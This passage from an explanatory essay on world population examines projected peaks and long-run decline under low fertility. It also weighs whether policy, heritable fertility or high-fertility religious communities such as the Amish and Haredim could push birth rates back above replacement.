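| IIASA, central scenario, 2026 | About 10 | About 2080 | About 10 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | About 9 | About 2056 | – |

(Figures are in billions.)

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick disagree with the UN partly about current fertility. They estimate that world fertility has already fallen to replacement, which they put at about 2.2 births per woman, while the UN does not expect that until the 2040s. Their evidence includes 37 countries that recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected. That is a shortfall of 9.3%, so the UN had projected nearly 18 million births in those countries, out of about 130 million worldwide. For most of the other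 births, especially in Africa, estimates depend on surveys rather than complete registers, so the UN's figures could be too high or too low. The registered births suggest that the UN's next revision will be lower again.

In all the projections made since 2020, the population peaks this century without a rise in death rates. Engelman warns that they assume no surprises and a steady rise in life expectancy. A war or a pandemic would mostly bring the peak forward. The peak would move into the next century only if fertility fell much more slowly in the countries where it is still high, or rose where it is low. In KC's high-fertility scenario, the populations of 169 of 200 countries are still growing in 2100, and the world has more than 15 billion people by 2300.

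### Why the peak would not be a plateau

On a chart that stops in 2100, the UN's projection looks very like the top of a logistic curve. The difference appears afterwards, because the growth rate per head doesn't stop falling when it reaches zero. With fertility below replacement, each generation is smaller than the one before by a constant proportion. If F is the number of children per woman and a generation lasts 30 years, then once the age structure has settled

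N(t) = N₀ × (F/2.1)^(t/30)

This is exponential decline. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is 1.5/2.1 = 0.71 times the size of the last, and the time for the population to halve is

30 × ln 2 / ln(2.1/1.5) = 62 years

| Children per woman | Recent example | Each generation relative to the last | Years to halve | Years to fall from 10 billion to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | East Asia | 0.57 | 37 | 120 |
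| 1.5 | Europe | 0.71 | 62 | 205 |
| 1.66 | United States in 2020 | 0.79 | 88 | 295 |
| 1.8 | Mexico | 0.86 | 135 | 450 |
| 2.0 | India | 0.95 | 430 | 1,400 |

Geruso and Spears calculate a slightly slower decline at 1.5 children per woman, 44% over two generations, because they count two children as replacement. When fertility is close to replacement, small differences in either number greatly change how long the population takes to halve. At 2.0 children per woman, halving would take centuries, and about twice as long if replacement were 2.05 instead of 2.1.

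Momentum delays the decline caused by low fertility. Schoen (2018), in *The time to decline*, asked how long it takes for the survivors of a group of babies and their living descendants to number fewer than the original group. If each generation is three-quarters the size of the last and everyone lives to 85, it takes about 150 years. For example, if 100 babies have descendants born at 30-year intervals, then in year 60 the original 100, their 75 children and their 56 grandchildren are all alive, for a total of 231. The total doesn't fall below 100 for good until year 145. This is why many countries with low fertility haven't begun to shrink, and why a growing population can be heading for a steep fall.

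Spears and colleagues projected the world's population by following the UN's projection to 2100, then moving every country gradually towards a common fertility rate and a life expectancy of 100 years. If the world converged on East Asia's rate of 1.2 children per woman, the population would fall to 1 billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and in scenarios of this type only about 26 billion more ever would be. Raising life expectancy to 120 made little difference, because the extra years come after childbearing age. Longer lives make a population larger for a time, but if fertility stays below replacement, it still shrinks at the same rate.

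As the population shrinks, it loses fewer people each year, but the percentage lost does not fall, and nothing in the arithmetic stops the decline. Spears and his colleagues say their model was not made for very small populations and that nobody can predict how people would respond after decades of depopulation, so they don't claim that humanity would shrink to nothing.

They also asked what would happen if people did respond, with fertility falling below replacement and later returning to it. The population would then level off at a size that depends on when the recovery begins. It would settle at about 8 billion if the recovery begins in 2125, but could be as low as 2 to 4 billion if it begins in 2175, depending on how far fertility had fallen. With fertility at 1.66 beforehand, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller, and a delay of 30 years makes it 19% smaller.

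Carrying capacity plays no part in any of these outcomes. On the island described earlier, crowding always brought the population back to 10,000. If the island's women instead have an average of 2.1 children because of habit or preference, the population stays constant at any size, whether 12,000, 8,000 or 300. A small disturbance, such as an epidemic or a decade of smaller families, would permanently change its size. A lasting plateau requires some force that raises fertility when the population is small and lowers it when it is large.

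### Does anything bring fertility back to replacement?

For a long time forecasters assumed that fertility would return to replacement after falling below it. The UN's 2004 projection that world population would settle at about 9 billion and stay there until 2300 depends on such a return. Spears and colleagues note that the UN has not updated that long-range projection. Its shorter-range projections assumed partial recoveries. According to *UN Population Report Foresees Rapid Global Aging*, from the advocacy group C-Fam, one earlier revision projected that Japan's fertility would rise from 1.3 to 1.81 births per woman by 2050. It had fallen to 1.15 by 2024. Other forecasters have dropped the assumption. The statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková estimated in 2023 that there is a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300.

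Little in the historical record suggests that fertility will return to replacement level. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), an economist's review of an article by Geruso and Spears, reports that they found 24 countries with good records where cohort fertility had fallen below 1.9. In none of them had a later cohort averaged 2.1. Annual rates have recovered a little more often, partly because of changes in the timing of births. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* reports that the rate rose in 47 countries after falling below replacement. The average rise was only 0.20, and only Georgia, Kazakhstan and Seychelles got back above replacement.

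This is good evidence about the next few decades but weaker evidence about the next few centuries. Most of the 24 countries have had low fertility for only two generations or so, and they are rich societies that share much of their culture, so they are not 24 independent trials. In the mid-1930s, when the total fertility rate was about 1.7 in England and in Sweden, many writers predicted depopulation, but by the late 1940s the rate was above 2.4 in both. The baby boom had particular causes that may not recur, including safer childbirth and a return to economic security after the Depression, but nobody in 1935 had forecast it.

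Malthus described the most natural candidate for a restoring force. When a population shrinks, each worker has more land, wages rise, housing gets cheaper, and couples can afford to marry and have children sooner. This works only if two conditions hold, and there are problems with both.

A shrinking population would have to make people noticeably richer. In the earlier formula for income per head, halving the population raises income by 26% if land's share of output is a third. In a modern economy, most income comes from skills, machines and organisation, so land's share is smaller. If it is a twentieth, the gain is only 3.5%. A smaller population would also have fewer inventors, which on Kremer's argument would slow income growth, and an ageing one would need more of its income for pensions and care. Spears and colleagues calculate that a world settled at 1.2 children per woman would have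 1.5 people over 65 for every adult of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019.

Housing is no more certain to get cheaper. Japan has about 9 million vacant homes, many of them in towns that young people have left, while rents in Tokyo remain high. Even where prices fall, the effect on births is ambiguous. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that more expensive housing makes owners richer and renters poorer, so cheaper housing does the reverse.

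The more serious difficulty is that higher income also has to raise fertility. In Malthus's England, people who earned more married earlier. Today, people in richer countries have fewer children. If higher income causes lower fertility, a shrinking population that becomes richer will have even fewer births, and this feedback will make it shrink further.

Later data have not supported a 2009 finding that fertility rises again at the highest levels of development. The demographer Mikko Myrskylä and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that, in the most developed countries, further progress in health, schooling and income went with slightly higher fertility. If that had continued, fertility might have returned to replacement by itself. But Norway, one of the most developed countries, had almost 2.0 children per woman in 2009 and 1.4 in 2023. *Fertility Rate Explorer*, a personal data tool and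 so only modest evidence, shows an average of 1.4 for countries with incomes above $40,000 a head and no upturn among them. Part of the earlier rise may have occurred because women who had put off children in the 1980s and 1990s had them around 2005.

The relationship may still change in another way. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect richer and better educated people to have more children than their poorer neighbours in the same country, and the richest countries may end up with the highest fertility. They still expect those rates to be below replacement, and write that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". Their guesses, in the conclusion that Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, are about 1.5 for northern Europe, 1.2 for Latin America and close to 1 for East Asia, with only very religious societies staying at 1.8.

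Low fertility might even sustain itself. The demographer Wolfgang Lutz and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that a country could fall into a "low fertility trap" once its people, workplaces and housing had adapted to small families. Children who grow up without siblings, for example, may come to see one child as normal. The idea is plausible but hard to confirm, because countries where fertility stayed low for other reasons would look the same.

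Governments could try to raise fertility where markets don't. Romania went further than any other country when it banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. The annual fertility rate shot up and then came down again, and Geruso and Spears find no effect on the number of children women had over their lifetimes. Many couples had babies earlier than they had planned and then stopped. Bonuses can work in the same way. If a payment persuades 10,000 couples to have their second child this year instead of three years from now, the total fertility rate is higher this year and lower three years later than it would have been without the payment.

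Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, but its total fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 over about a decade. The rate might have fallen further without the money. Singapore would need 2.4 times as many births to reach replacement, and a country with a rate of 1.5 would need 1.4 times as many. No pronatal programme has had a lasting effect nearly that large.

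Policy has been much more effective at lowering births than at raising them. China's "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign of the 1970s, which pressed couples to marry later, space births and have fewer of them, accounts for about 30% of the fall in Chinese fertility before 1980, when the one-child policy began. Fertility was falling anyway, and the campaign used harsh penalties. It also led some families to neglect or kill baby girls. Its success is weak evidence that a government could raise births, especially by means its citizens would accept.

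A government facing depopulation might try harder to raise fertility than any has so far. Some countries have had low fertility for decades, but few have lost a quarter or half of their population. A state losing schools, soldiers and taxpayers on that scale might spend a tenth of its income on parents, or change working life in ways nobody has tried. Geruso and Spears can show that existing policies have failed, but not that every possible policy would.

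Fertility could also rise without any policy or change in prices if families and communities who keep having many children become a larger share of each generation. Spears and colleagues and KC both leave out this possibility because they assume that all countries eventually converge on one fertility rate.

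## Will inherited differences in family size push birth rates back up?

Family size is partly genetic, which is one reason large families might make up a growing share of each generation and so raise average fertility. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who attacked the logistic curve in Geneva in 1927, made this argument in *The Inheritance of Human Fertility*, a chapter of his 1930 book on natural selection.

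### Fisher's peeresses

Fisher used 1,000 pairs of mothers and daughters from the British peerage. Daughters who were only children had 2.97 children on average, and those from families of 12 or more had 6.44. On average, each extra child a mother had went with 0.21 more children for her daughter. Each extra child a paternal grandmother had went with 0.107 more for her granddaughter. This is almost exactly half, as expected if the resemblance is genetic, because children get half their genes from each parent. Fisher doubled the 0.21 and concluded that genes accounted for about 40% of the variation in family size.

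Selection on that scale would be fast. Fisher imagined a population in which 3% of people belong to a strain that has twice as many children as the other 97%. The strain doubles in size relative to the rest every generation, so the two groups are about equal after five generations, and after ten the strain makes up 97% of the population.

The halving is good evidence that families passed on something more lasting than the example mothers set for their daughters. If daughters had only copied a fifth of the difference between their mothers and the average, the figure for grandmothers would have been about 0.04 (0.21 × 0.21). But wealth and religion also last for generations, and Fisher admitted that his grandmother figure had a large sampling error.

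His data were also unusually favourable. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* (Murphy, 2013) reports that the original researchers found mother-daughter correlations from 0.04 to 0.21. Fisher's 40% is about double the highest, which came from couples whose marriages had lasted at least 15 years in both generations. Doubling the lowest, which came from 4,418 pairs with looser restrictions, would give 8%.

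### How researchers estimate heritability

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers usually separate genes from upbringing by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Doubling the difference between the two groups' correlations for a trait gives its heritability. If the correlation in number of children is 0.35 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, heritability is 0.30, the shared home accounts for 0.05, and the remaining 0.65 reflects whatever makes identical twins differ, including luck.

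*Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour* (Mills and Tropf, 2024) reviews twin studies and gives heritability ranges of 24% to 43% for women's number of children and 24% to 28% for men's. An American study and some Danish birth cohorts showed no genetic effect. Twin studies also count as genetic any extra similarity that arises because people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins.

Genomic studies avoid that problem by testing whether unrelated people who happen to share slightly more of their common genetic variants also have more similar family sizes. Among British and Dutch women, common variants explained 10% of the variation in number of children and 15% of the variation in age at first birth. This method misses rare variants, so its estimates should be lower than those from twin studies. Predicting family size from a person's DNA is harder. An early genetic score explained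 only about 0.2% of the variation in number of children, though newer scores explain up to 6% for some reproductive traits.

A heritability of 0.3 means that genetic differences account for about 30% of the variation in family size among the women studied, not that genes set 30% of each woman's family size. It doesn't depend on the average. If every woman in a country had exactly one child fewer, average fertility would fall sharply but heritability would stay the same. Heritability also doesn't show how the genes work. They could affect how much people want children, how religious they are or how long they stay in school.

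### Why heritability was low before contraception

Murphy cites a study of 10,931 English mothers and daughters from the mid-sixteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, which found a correlation of only 0.02 between their family sizes. The correlation was similar in a French village in the early nineteenth century. Among Danish twins, the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the demographic transition and rose as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

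Fisher's theory of natural selection explains the low starting point. Genes that raise the number of surviving children spread until nearly everyone has them, and then they no longer cause differences between people. Contraception, paid work and schooling changed which traits affected family size. Before reliable contraception, a sex drive was enough to produce children, whereas now people who actively want them have more. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* notes that researchers studying times without contraception have found no inherited differences in the ability to conceive, so inherited differences in family size more likely come from the wish for children.

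One exception is the Hutterites, a North American religious community that did not limit births. Their family sizes had correlations of 0.31 between couples and their sons and 0.23 between couples and their daughters. Their lives were very uniform, which may have made inherited differences easier to see, but the sample was only 161 family trees.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a simple rule for how fast a trait changes under selection:

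R = h²S

R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, h² is the heritability, and S is the selection differential, which measures how far the parents of the next generation differ from the whole population. For fertility, S is the average size of the family that a child grows up in minus the average number of children per woman.

These two averages differ because large families contain more children. Suppose four women have 0, 1, 2 and 3 children, an average of 1.5. Of the six children, one grows up in a one-child family, two in a two-child family and three in a three-child family, so the average child's family has 14/6 = 2.33 children. S is therefore 2.33 − 1.5 = 0.83.

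In general, if family sizes have mean m and variance v, the average child's family has m + v/m children, so

S = v/m

Demographers often approximate family sizes with a Poisson distribution, which describes births occurring at random at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so S is one child. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility then rises by 0.3 children per generation whatever its level. A country at 1.5 children goes to 1.8 and then 2.1, and a country at 6 goes to 6.3.

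### Collins and Page's projection

Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, changed one assumption in the UN's projection model. The UN had assumed that a country's fertility fluctuates around a long-run average after the country completes the demographic transition. Collins and Page replaced this with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years.

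| | UN-style model | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population in 2100 | 660 million | about 800 million |

The probability that the world's population would stop growing this century fell below 5%. Africa's figures hardly changed, because most African countries would still be going through the transition for much of the century, and the two models are the same during that period.

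The European result can be reproduced with simple arithmetic. The model moves in five-year steps, and an increase of 0.3 per generation is 0.05 per step. Europe's fertility was about 1.6 in 2010–15, and 17 steps add 0.85, which gives 2.45. The projected rise therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed increase of 0.3 per generation.

That number also rules out a plateau, because growth per head keeps increasing with each generation. If fertility kept rising at this pace after 2100, the population would reach roughly 28 billion by 2200 and 190 billion by 2300. Collins and Page did not project that far, but they concluded that there was no particular reason to expect the population to stabilise by itself. Selection should eventually use up the genetic differences it works on, as it seems to have done before the transition, so a constant heritability of 0.3 becomes less plausible the further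 the calculation extends.

In *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, the journalist Robert VerBruggen points out that Collins and Page assumed a Poisson distribution when they could have used actual family sizes, although research suggests that the Poisson fits well. The choice matters because S depends on how much family size varies. Fisher discusses 10,276 married women in New South Wales around 1900 who had a mean of 6.19 children with a variance of 16.18, so S was 2.6. In a society where most couples want two children, S could be well below one. If 15% of women have no children, 20% have one, 45% have two, 15% have three and 5% have four, S is 0.62. The same heritability would then raise fertility by 0.19 per generation.

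### What surveys of families imply

With a heritability of 0.3, the breeder's equation predicts that fertility will rise by 0.3 children when the average child comes from a family one child larger than the average woman's. This implies that people have, on average, about 0.3 more children for each additional sibling, which surveys can check directly.

Murphy's surveys of 28 developed countries show a much weaker link. The median correlation between people's number of siblings and number of children was 0.14. In the largest set of surveys, only children had 1.50 children on average and people with four siblings had 2.08, a difference of about 0.15 per sibling. When Murphy compared people of the same age and sex within each country, each extra sibling was associated with about 4% more children, or 0.08 more for someone who would otherwise have two. These figures include everything parents pass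 on, so the genetic effect can hardly be larger unless upbringing works in the opposite direction.

The table shows what different rates would mean for a country with 1.5 children per woman, if S is one child and nothing else affects fertility.

| Rise per generation | Where the figure comes from | Years to reach 2.1 | Population decline by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Collins and Page | 60 | 27% |
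| 0.15 | Murphy, simple comparison | 120 | 47% |
| 0.10 | Common genetic variants | 180 | 61% |
| 0.08 | Murphy, same country, age and sex | 225 | 70% |

(The declines leave out momentum, which would delay them.)

One reason for the gap between 0.3 and the survey figures may be that the genes that led mothers to have large families are partly different from those that lead their children to do so. Twin studies can't detect this difference because they compare people of the same age.

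Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, found effects of similar size in poorer countries. His data covered 966,498 women in 40 countries in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean. He compared women's average fertility with what it would have been if all their mothers had had the same number of children. Where the total fertility rate was below three, all forms of inheritance together raised it by 4% on average. At 2.5 children per woman, that is 0.1 of a child, a third of what the breeder's equation gives at a heritability of 0.3. The largest effects were 6% to 10%.

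Where fertility was still high, the effect was close to zero, and in some older cohorts it was negative. Vogl explains this by education. Before the transition, better-off parents had more children and also gave them more schooling. By the time their daughters grew up, educated women were having small families, so women with many siblings sometimes had fewer children than other women. A generation later, educated women both came from small families and had small families, so the link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes became positive. Among Bolivian women born in 1945–54, the number of siblings was unrelated to how many children they had by age 25, but among those born in 1975–83, each additional sibling was associated with 0.08 more children.

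Vogl's results support the claim that selection pushes against falling fertility, and does so more strongly as the transition advances. They also show that a change in schooling can end the resemblance between mothers and daughters within one generation. Vogl didn't measure genes, so the 4% includes inherited education, income and custom.

### Half a century in the other direction

Fertility in developed countries fell from 2.81 children per woman in 1950–55 to 1.56 in 1995–2000. Over those 45 years, selection would have raised it by 0.45, according to the breeder's equation at 0.3. Other influences must therefore have lowered it by about 1.7, nearly four times as much.

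In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012), Collins and Richards proposed that the recovery of fertility in developed countries to 1.66 births per woman by 2005–10 was the start of a broad rise to above replacement. In their simulations, the recovery took between one and 19 generations, depending on how common the genes for high fertility were and whether a single copy was enough to have an effect.

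The recovery didn't last, as Norway's fall after 2009 showed. South Korea's rate was 0.92 in 2019, when Collins and Page's paper appeared, and *Replacement Fertility* (2024) reports that it had dropped to 0.72 by 2023. The breeder's equation would have predicted a rise to 0.96. South Korea's rate has edged up since 2023, and a few years is too short a period to test a process that takes generations. But population forecasts have fallen too. The UN now projects 10.2 billion people in 2100, which is 1.1 billion below Collins and Page's baseline. That reduction is as large as the increase they expected from heritability.

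Collins and Page acknowledged that new ways of living could delay the rise, and that their simulations assumed no further shocks. They thought big shocks had become less likely, because in rich countries people already had almost complete control over births, child mortality was close to zero and women worked nearly as much as men. Norway met all of those conditions in 2009, but its fertility then fell by more than a quarter.

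Mills and Tropf describe a similar mismatch in the timing of births. Genes that favour an early first birth have been spreading, because the women who carry them have more children. Yet since the 1970s, the average age at which women have their first child has risen by four to five years in most industrialised countries. Mills and Tropf conclude that education, work and contraception have had a much stronger influence than natural selection.

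### Genes whose effects depend on their surroundings

Selection raises fertility steadily only if the same genes keep producing large families. Mills and Tropf describe a study of 35,062 people in six countries, which found that combining data from different places and periods hid up to 75% of the genetic effects on number of children but none of those on height. The genes that make people tall seem to be the same everywhere, but those that lead to large families depend on when and where people live.

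This could happen with contraception. A forgetful woman who relies on a daily pill is more likely to have an unplanned child, so genes for forgetfulness would spread. Once such women can use an implant that works for years, those genes no longer add births, and the earlier selection no longer raises fertility. Genes for wanting a third child would have a more lasting effect, but researchers can't yet say how much of the measured heritability comes from such preferences.

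The heritability of fertility is also uncertain. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a study of birth intervals that controlled carefully for outside influences and estimated the genetic share of the variation in fertility at about 0.15, half the figure Collins and Page used.

### Hanson's doubt and Page's reply

In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson is suspicious of the claim that selection is about to reverse the decline. He sees no sign that it did so during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or during the last few centuries of falling fertility. He accepts that it could happen and would welcome it, since he expects depopulation to harm the economy and innovation.

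The ancient examples are weak evidence. Historians have no reliable figures for Roman family sizes, and if fertility was barely heritable before modern contraception, selection would have had little effect on it. The recent decline is better evidence, because fertility fell even though it was substantially heritable for much of that period.

Page replied that the question was fair and needed more research on how culture and heredity interact. He added that the effect of heritability accumulates from one generation to the next, so those who expect low fertility to last have to explain how culture can keep cancelling it.

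The effect that culture has to cancel is small, however. At the strength Murphy's surveys suggest, selection adds 0.03 to 0.05 births per woman each decade, and Norway's fertility fell by more than ten times that much between 2009 and 2023. Selection would eventually raise fertility if the conditions that affect family size stayed much the same for several generations, but that hasn't happened in any industrial country so far. Even if it did, most of the population could be gone before fertility returned to 2.1.

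## Will high-fertility communities come to dominate?

Along with their genes, parents pass on their religion, including its rules about marriage and birth control. In a few communities, most children raised this way go on to have large families too. In his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that strictly religious people become a larger share of each generation because they have many children and keep most of them in the faith, while secular people have few. If this goes on for long enough, population will grow again regardless of everyone else's fertility.

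An example shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose that 95 of 100 women belong to a majority who average 1.5 children, and five belong to a minority who average three. Suppose also that every daughter stays in her mother's group and each group's fertility stays constant. With replacement fertility at 2.1, the majority shrinks by 29% each generation and the minority grows by 43%. The total falls to 46 women after four generations, or about 120 years, and then starts to rise. After eight generations there are 93 women, and more than nine in ten belong to the former minority.

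### The Amish and the Haredim

The usual examples are the Amish, a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews.

The Amish numbered several thousand in 1910. By June 2026 there were 421,200, a third more than in 2017, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Cory Anderson, a researcher at Penn State, studied records of about 263,000 Amish people and found that women have 6.1 children on average. About 85% of people born Amish remain Amish. Converts add little to this growth, since Anderson found only 154 in 70 or 80 years.

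Women have 6.1 children on average, of whom 5.2 stay in the community, about 2.5 times the replacement level. If a generation lasts 28 years, the population doubles roughly every 22 years, which matches its growth rate since 2017.

In *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, Regev and Miletzky (2026) count 1.31 million Haredim in Israel, or 12.9% of the population. Haredi women average 6.2 births. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community, and 1.5% of other young Jews join it. Allowing for both, the community grows by 3.45% a year. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, give higher figures of 1.45 million people and 4.2% growth. Regev and Miletzky identify Haredim from administrative records, such as schooling and place of residence, and say this more precise method gives lower numbers than the usual estimates.

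The table extends these growth rates into the future.

| Group and growth rate | After 100 years | After 200 years | Years to pass 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish, doubling every 20 years | 13 million | 430 million | 284 |
| Amish, at the average pace of 2017–26 (3.1% a year) | 9 million | 210 million | 317 |
| Amish, at the pace of the latest year (2.5%) | 5 million | 58 million | 400 |
| Haredim in Israel, at 3.45% a year | 39 million | 1.2 billion | 257 |

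The often-quoted doubling time of 20 years is slightly too short for recent Amish growth. Growth was slower still in the latest year, but one year is weak evidence because the Young Center compiles its estimates from almanacs, directories and letters to Amish newspapers. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) notes that the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, apparently shrank by 265 people while gaining ten congregations, and suggests that a change in counting may partly explain this.

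Even at the faster rates, the two groups together would number about 50 million in a century, or 0.6% of today's world population. That is too few to prevent a global decline in the next hundred years, though they could reverse one later. For that to happen, the Amish would have to double about 14 more times, maintaining their fertility, retention and low death rates while growing from a thousandth of the American population to most of the world's.

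### How many children have to stay

In the example of the 100 women, every daughter followed her mother. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) models what happens when some do not. The model has high-fertility and low-fertility women, who have on average F_H and F_L daughters respectively, on a scale where 1 is replacement. The retention rate p_H is the share of high-type women's daughters who become high-type adults, and p_L is the share of low-type women's daughters who become low-type adults.

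If the daughters of low types never switch, each generation of high types is p_H × F_H times as large as the last. The high group shrinks if

p_H × F_H < 1

In that case the whole population shrinks in the long run, because the low types cannot replace themselves either. A minority averaging three children has F_H = 3/2.1 = 1.43, so it needs to keep at least 70% of its daughters. The next table shows what happens to the 100 women at different retention rates.

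| Retention in the minority | Women after 4 generations | Women after 8 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46 | 93 | Grows by 43% per generation |
| 85% | 40 | 40 | Grows by 21% per generation |
| 70% | 35 | 18 | Levels off at 12.5 |
| 60% | 33 | 12 | Shrinks towards zero |

The Amish and the Haredim pass this test easily. The Amish average 6.1 children per woman, so almost two-thirds of their children could leave the community without its population shrinking. A group that averages 2.5 children would shrink if more than 16% left.

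Arenberg and his colleagues also consider people moving in both directions between the groups. In their example, high-type women average 1.2 daughters and low-type women 0.33, or about 2.5 and 0.7 children. (South Korea's rate in 2023 was close to 0.7.) The high group is more culturally attractive, with 80% of its daughters staying, compared with 75% of the low group's.

After enough generations, about 755 of every 1,000 women are high types. They have 906 daughters, of whom 725 stay high and 181 become low. The 245 low types have 81 daughters, of whom 61 stay low and 20 become high. The next generation therefore has 745 high types and 242 low types, or 987 women in total. The population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, even though most women have more children than replacement requires.

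The general condition for decline is

p_H × F_H < [1 − F_H F_L + F_L (F_H − 1) p_L] / (1 − F_L)

With these numbers, the left-hand side is 0.96 and the right-hand side is 0.975. Recruits from the low group have lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.975. If the high group keeps 85% of its daughters, the left-hand side rises to 1.02 and the growth factor to about 1.04. The break-even retention rate is 81.3%, so a difference of a few percentage points in retention determines whether humanity eventually dies out or grows without limit. Either process would be slow. At a growth factor of 0.987, the population halves in about 1,600 years, and at 1.04 it doubles in about 550.

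In the shrinking version, women from large families still have larger families than average, so a survey would find a positive correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes, like those Murphy found in real countries. Arenberg and his colleagues think the main error in this debate is inferring long-run growth from such a correlation and the existence of a high-fertility group.

The model fixes retention rates, so a high-fertility community loses the same share of its children when it is 1% of the population as when it is 90%. This may understate growth, because children who leave a small minority join the society around them, whereas those who leave a large majority may find few people living differently. Arenberg and his colleagues also built versions in which retention depends on each type's share of the population, and in some of these the population still shrinks. It is still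 an open question how leaving would work in a society where the strict group is the majority.

### Falling fertility inside high-fertility groups

High-fertility groups may not keep their fertility above replacement. Arenberg and his colleagues looked at 48 mostly poor and middle-income countries with nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births. They compared the number of children that women born between 1950 and 1989 had by age 30. The number fell in 46 of the 48 countries. This could just mean that women were having children later, but the researchers report similar declines at later ages.

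Indian women can be divided into 16 groups by region, urban or rural residence, religion (Muslim or not) and whether they had any schooling. Fertility fell in all 16, including the groups where it was highest.

In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but cohort fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Religious communities also have trouble retaining members, and the share of Americans who call themselves religious dropped from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

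The link between the size of the family a woman grew up in and how many children she has can also weaken over time. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, after allowing for social background, this link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most studies of other rich countries have found a stable or growing link, so France may be an exception.

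This is strong evidence that an ordinary high-fertility population will have smaller families as it gets richer and better educated, but weaker evidence about the Amish. A country or a churchgoing public can't expel members who break its rules, and most don't run their own schools or limit contact with outsiders. One exception is enough for Kaufmann's argument, and it may be a group unlike any in these data.

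High fertility in such communities has not always lasted, however. Among the Hutterites, who live in isolated colonies, married women born up to the early 1900s averaged about 10 children. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, the Hutterites strictly rejected birth control until at least the second half of the twentieth century. Their families have since become much smaller.

Israel's history also shows the risk of extrapolating from current fertility. Arab women there had more children than Haredi women between 1970 and 1978, and their fertility was 6.2 children per woman in 1973. Someone projecting those rates forward would have picked Israeli Arabs as the group most likely to dominate, but their fertility is now 2.6. Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, so very large Haredi families are partly a product of the last few decades.

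### New ways of living with few children

If people with low fertility leave fewer descendants to inherit it, low fertility needs another source to persist. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled fertility decline as the spread of new lifestyles, which people pick up partly from their parents and partly from others.

The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* describes one version of a simulation with a single new low-fertility lifestyle. Over 25 generations, fertility first drops, much as it has in reality, and then rises and keeps rising. The lifestyle spreads at first because people copy it from one another. But those who adopt it have fewer children to pass it on to, and people with larger families eventually outnumber them.

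In another version, new lifestyles keep appearing, and fertility can stay low as long as they arrive quickly enough. In the example of the 100 women, 46 are left by the fourth generation and the minority is about to reverse the decline. If a new lifestyle then draws 95% of the population, including most of the former minority, back to 1.5 children, about 21 women are left four generations later. If the same thing happens again, fewer than 10 are left after another four. Selection favours large families throughout, but each new lifestyle arrives before the minority can reverse the decline.

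Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, treats the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility as separate questions that may have different causes, and lists this model among explanations of maintenance. She finds no evidence that small families leave more descendants in the long run by raising richer, better educated children, so the selection against small families seems to be real.

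It is harder to judge whether new lifestyles will keep arriving. Mass schooling, the pill and paid careers for women reached most rich countries within about a century, and fertility in places such as Norway has fallen again since 2009. That is fast compared with the four generations in the example, but it covers only a short stretch of history. The argument by Kolk and his colleagues also requires new lifestyles to reach the high-fertility minority as well as the majority, and a community that deliberately screens out new ways of living may be unaffected by most of them.

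Arenberg and his colleagues also model population decline, but with a different mechanism. Their model has only two fertility types and no innovation, and the steady departure of children from the high-fertility group is enough to cause the decline.

### Dividing Americans by religion or by race

Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, are more confident that growth will return. They use a Bisin–Verdier model, in which parents put effort into passing on their own identity, and children they fail to persuade adopt one from the society around them. Their version also lets parents choose how many children to have, and they set its parameters using American and world data.

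One study finds that groups with high fertility and high retention persist, make up a growing share of the population and eventually make the total population grow. In its simulation of the world over ten generations, Muslims become the largest religious tradition. It concludes that extinction is unlikely even if fertility is below replacement in every country.

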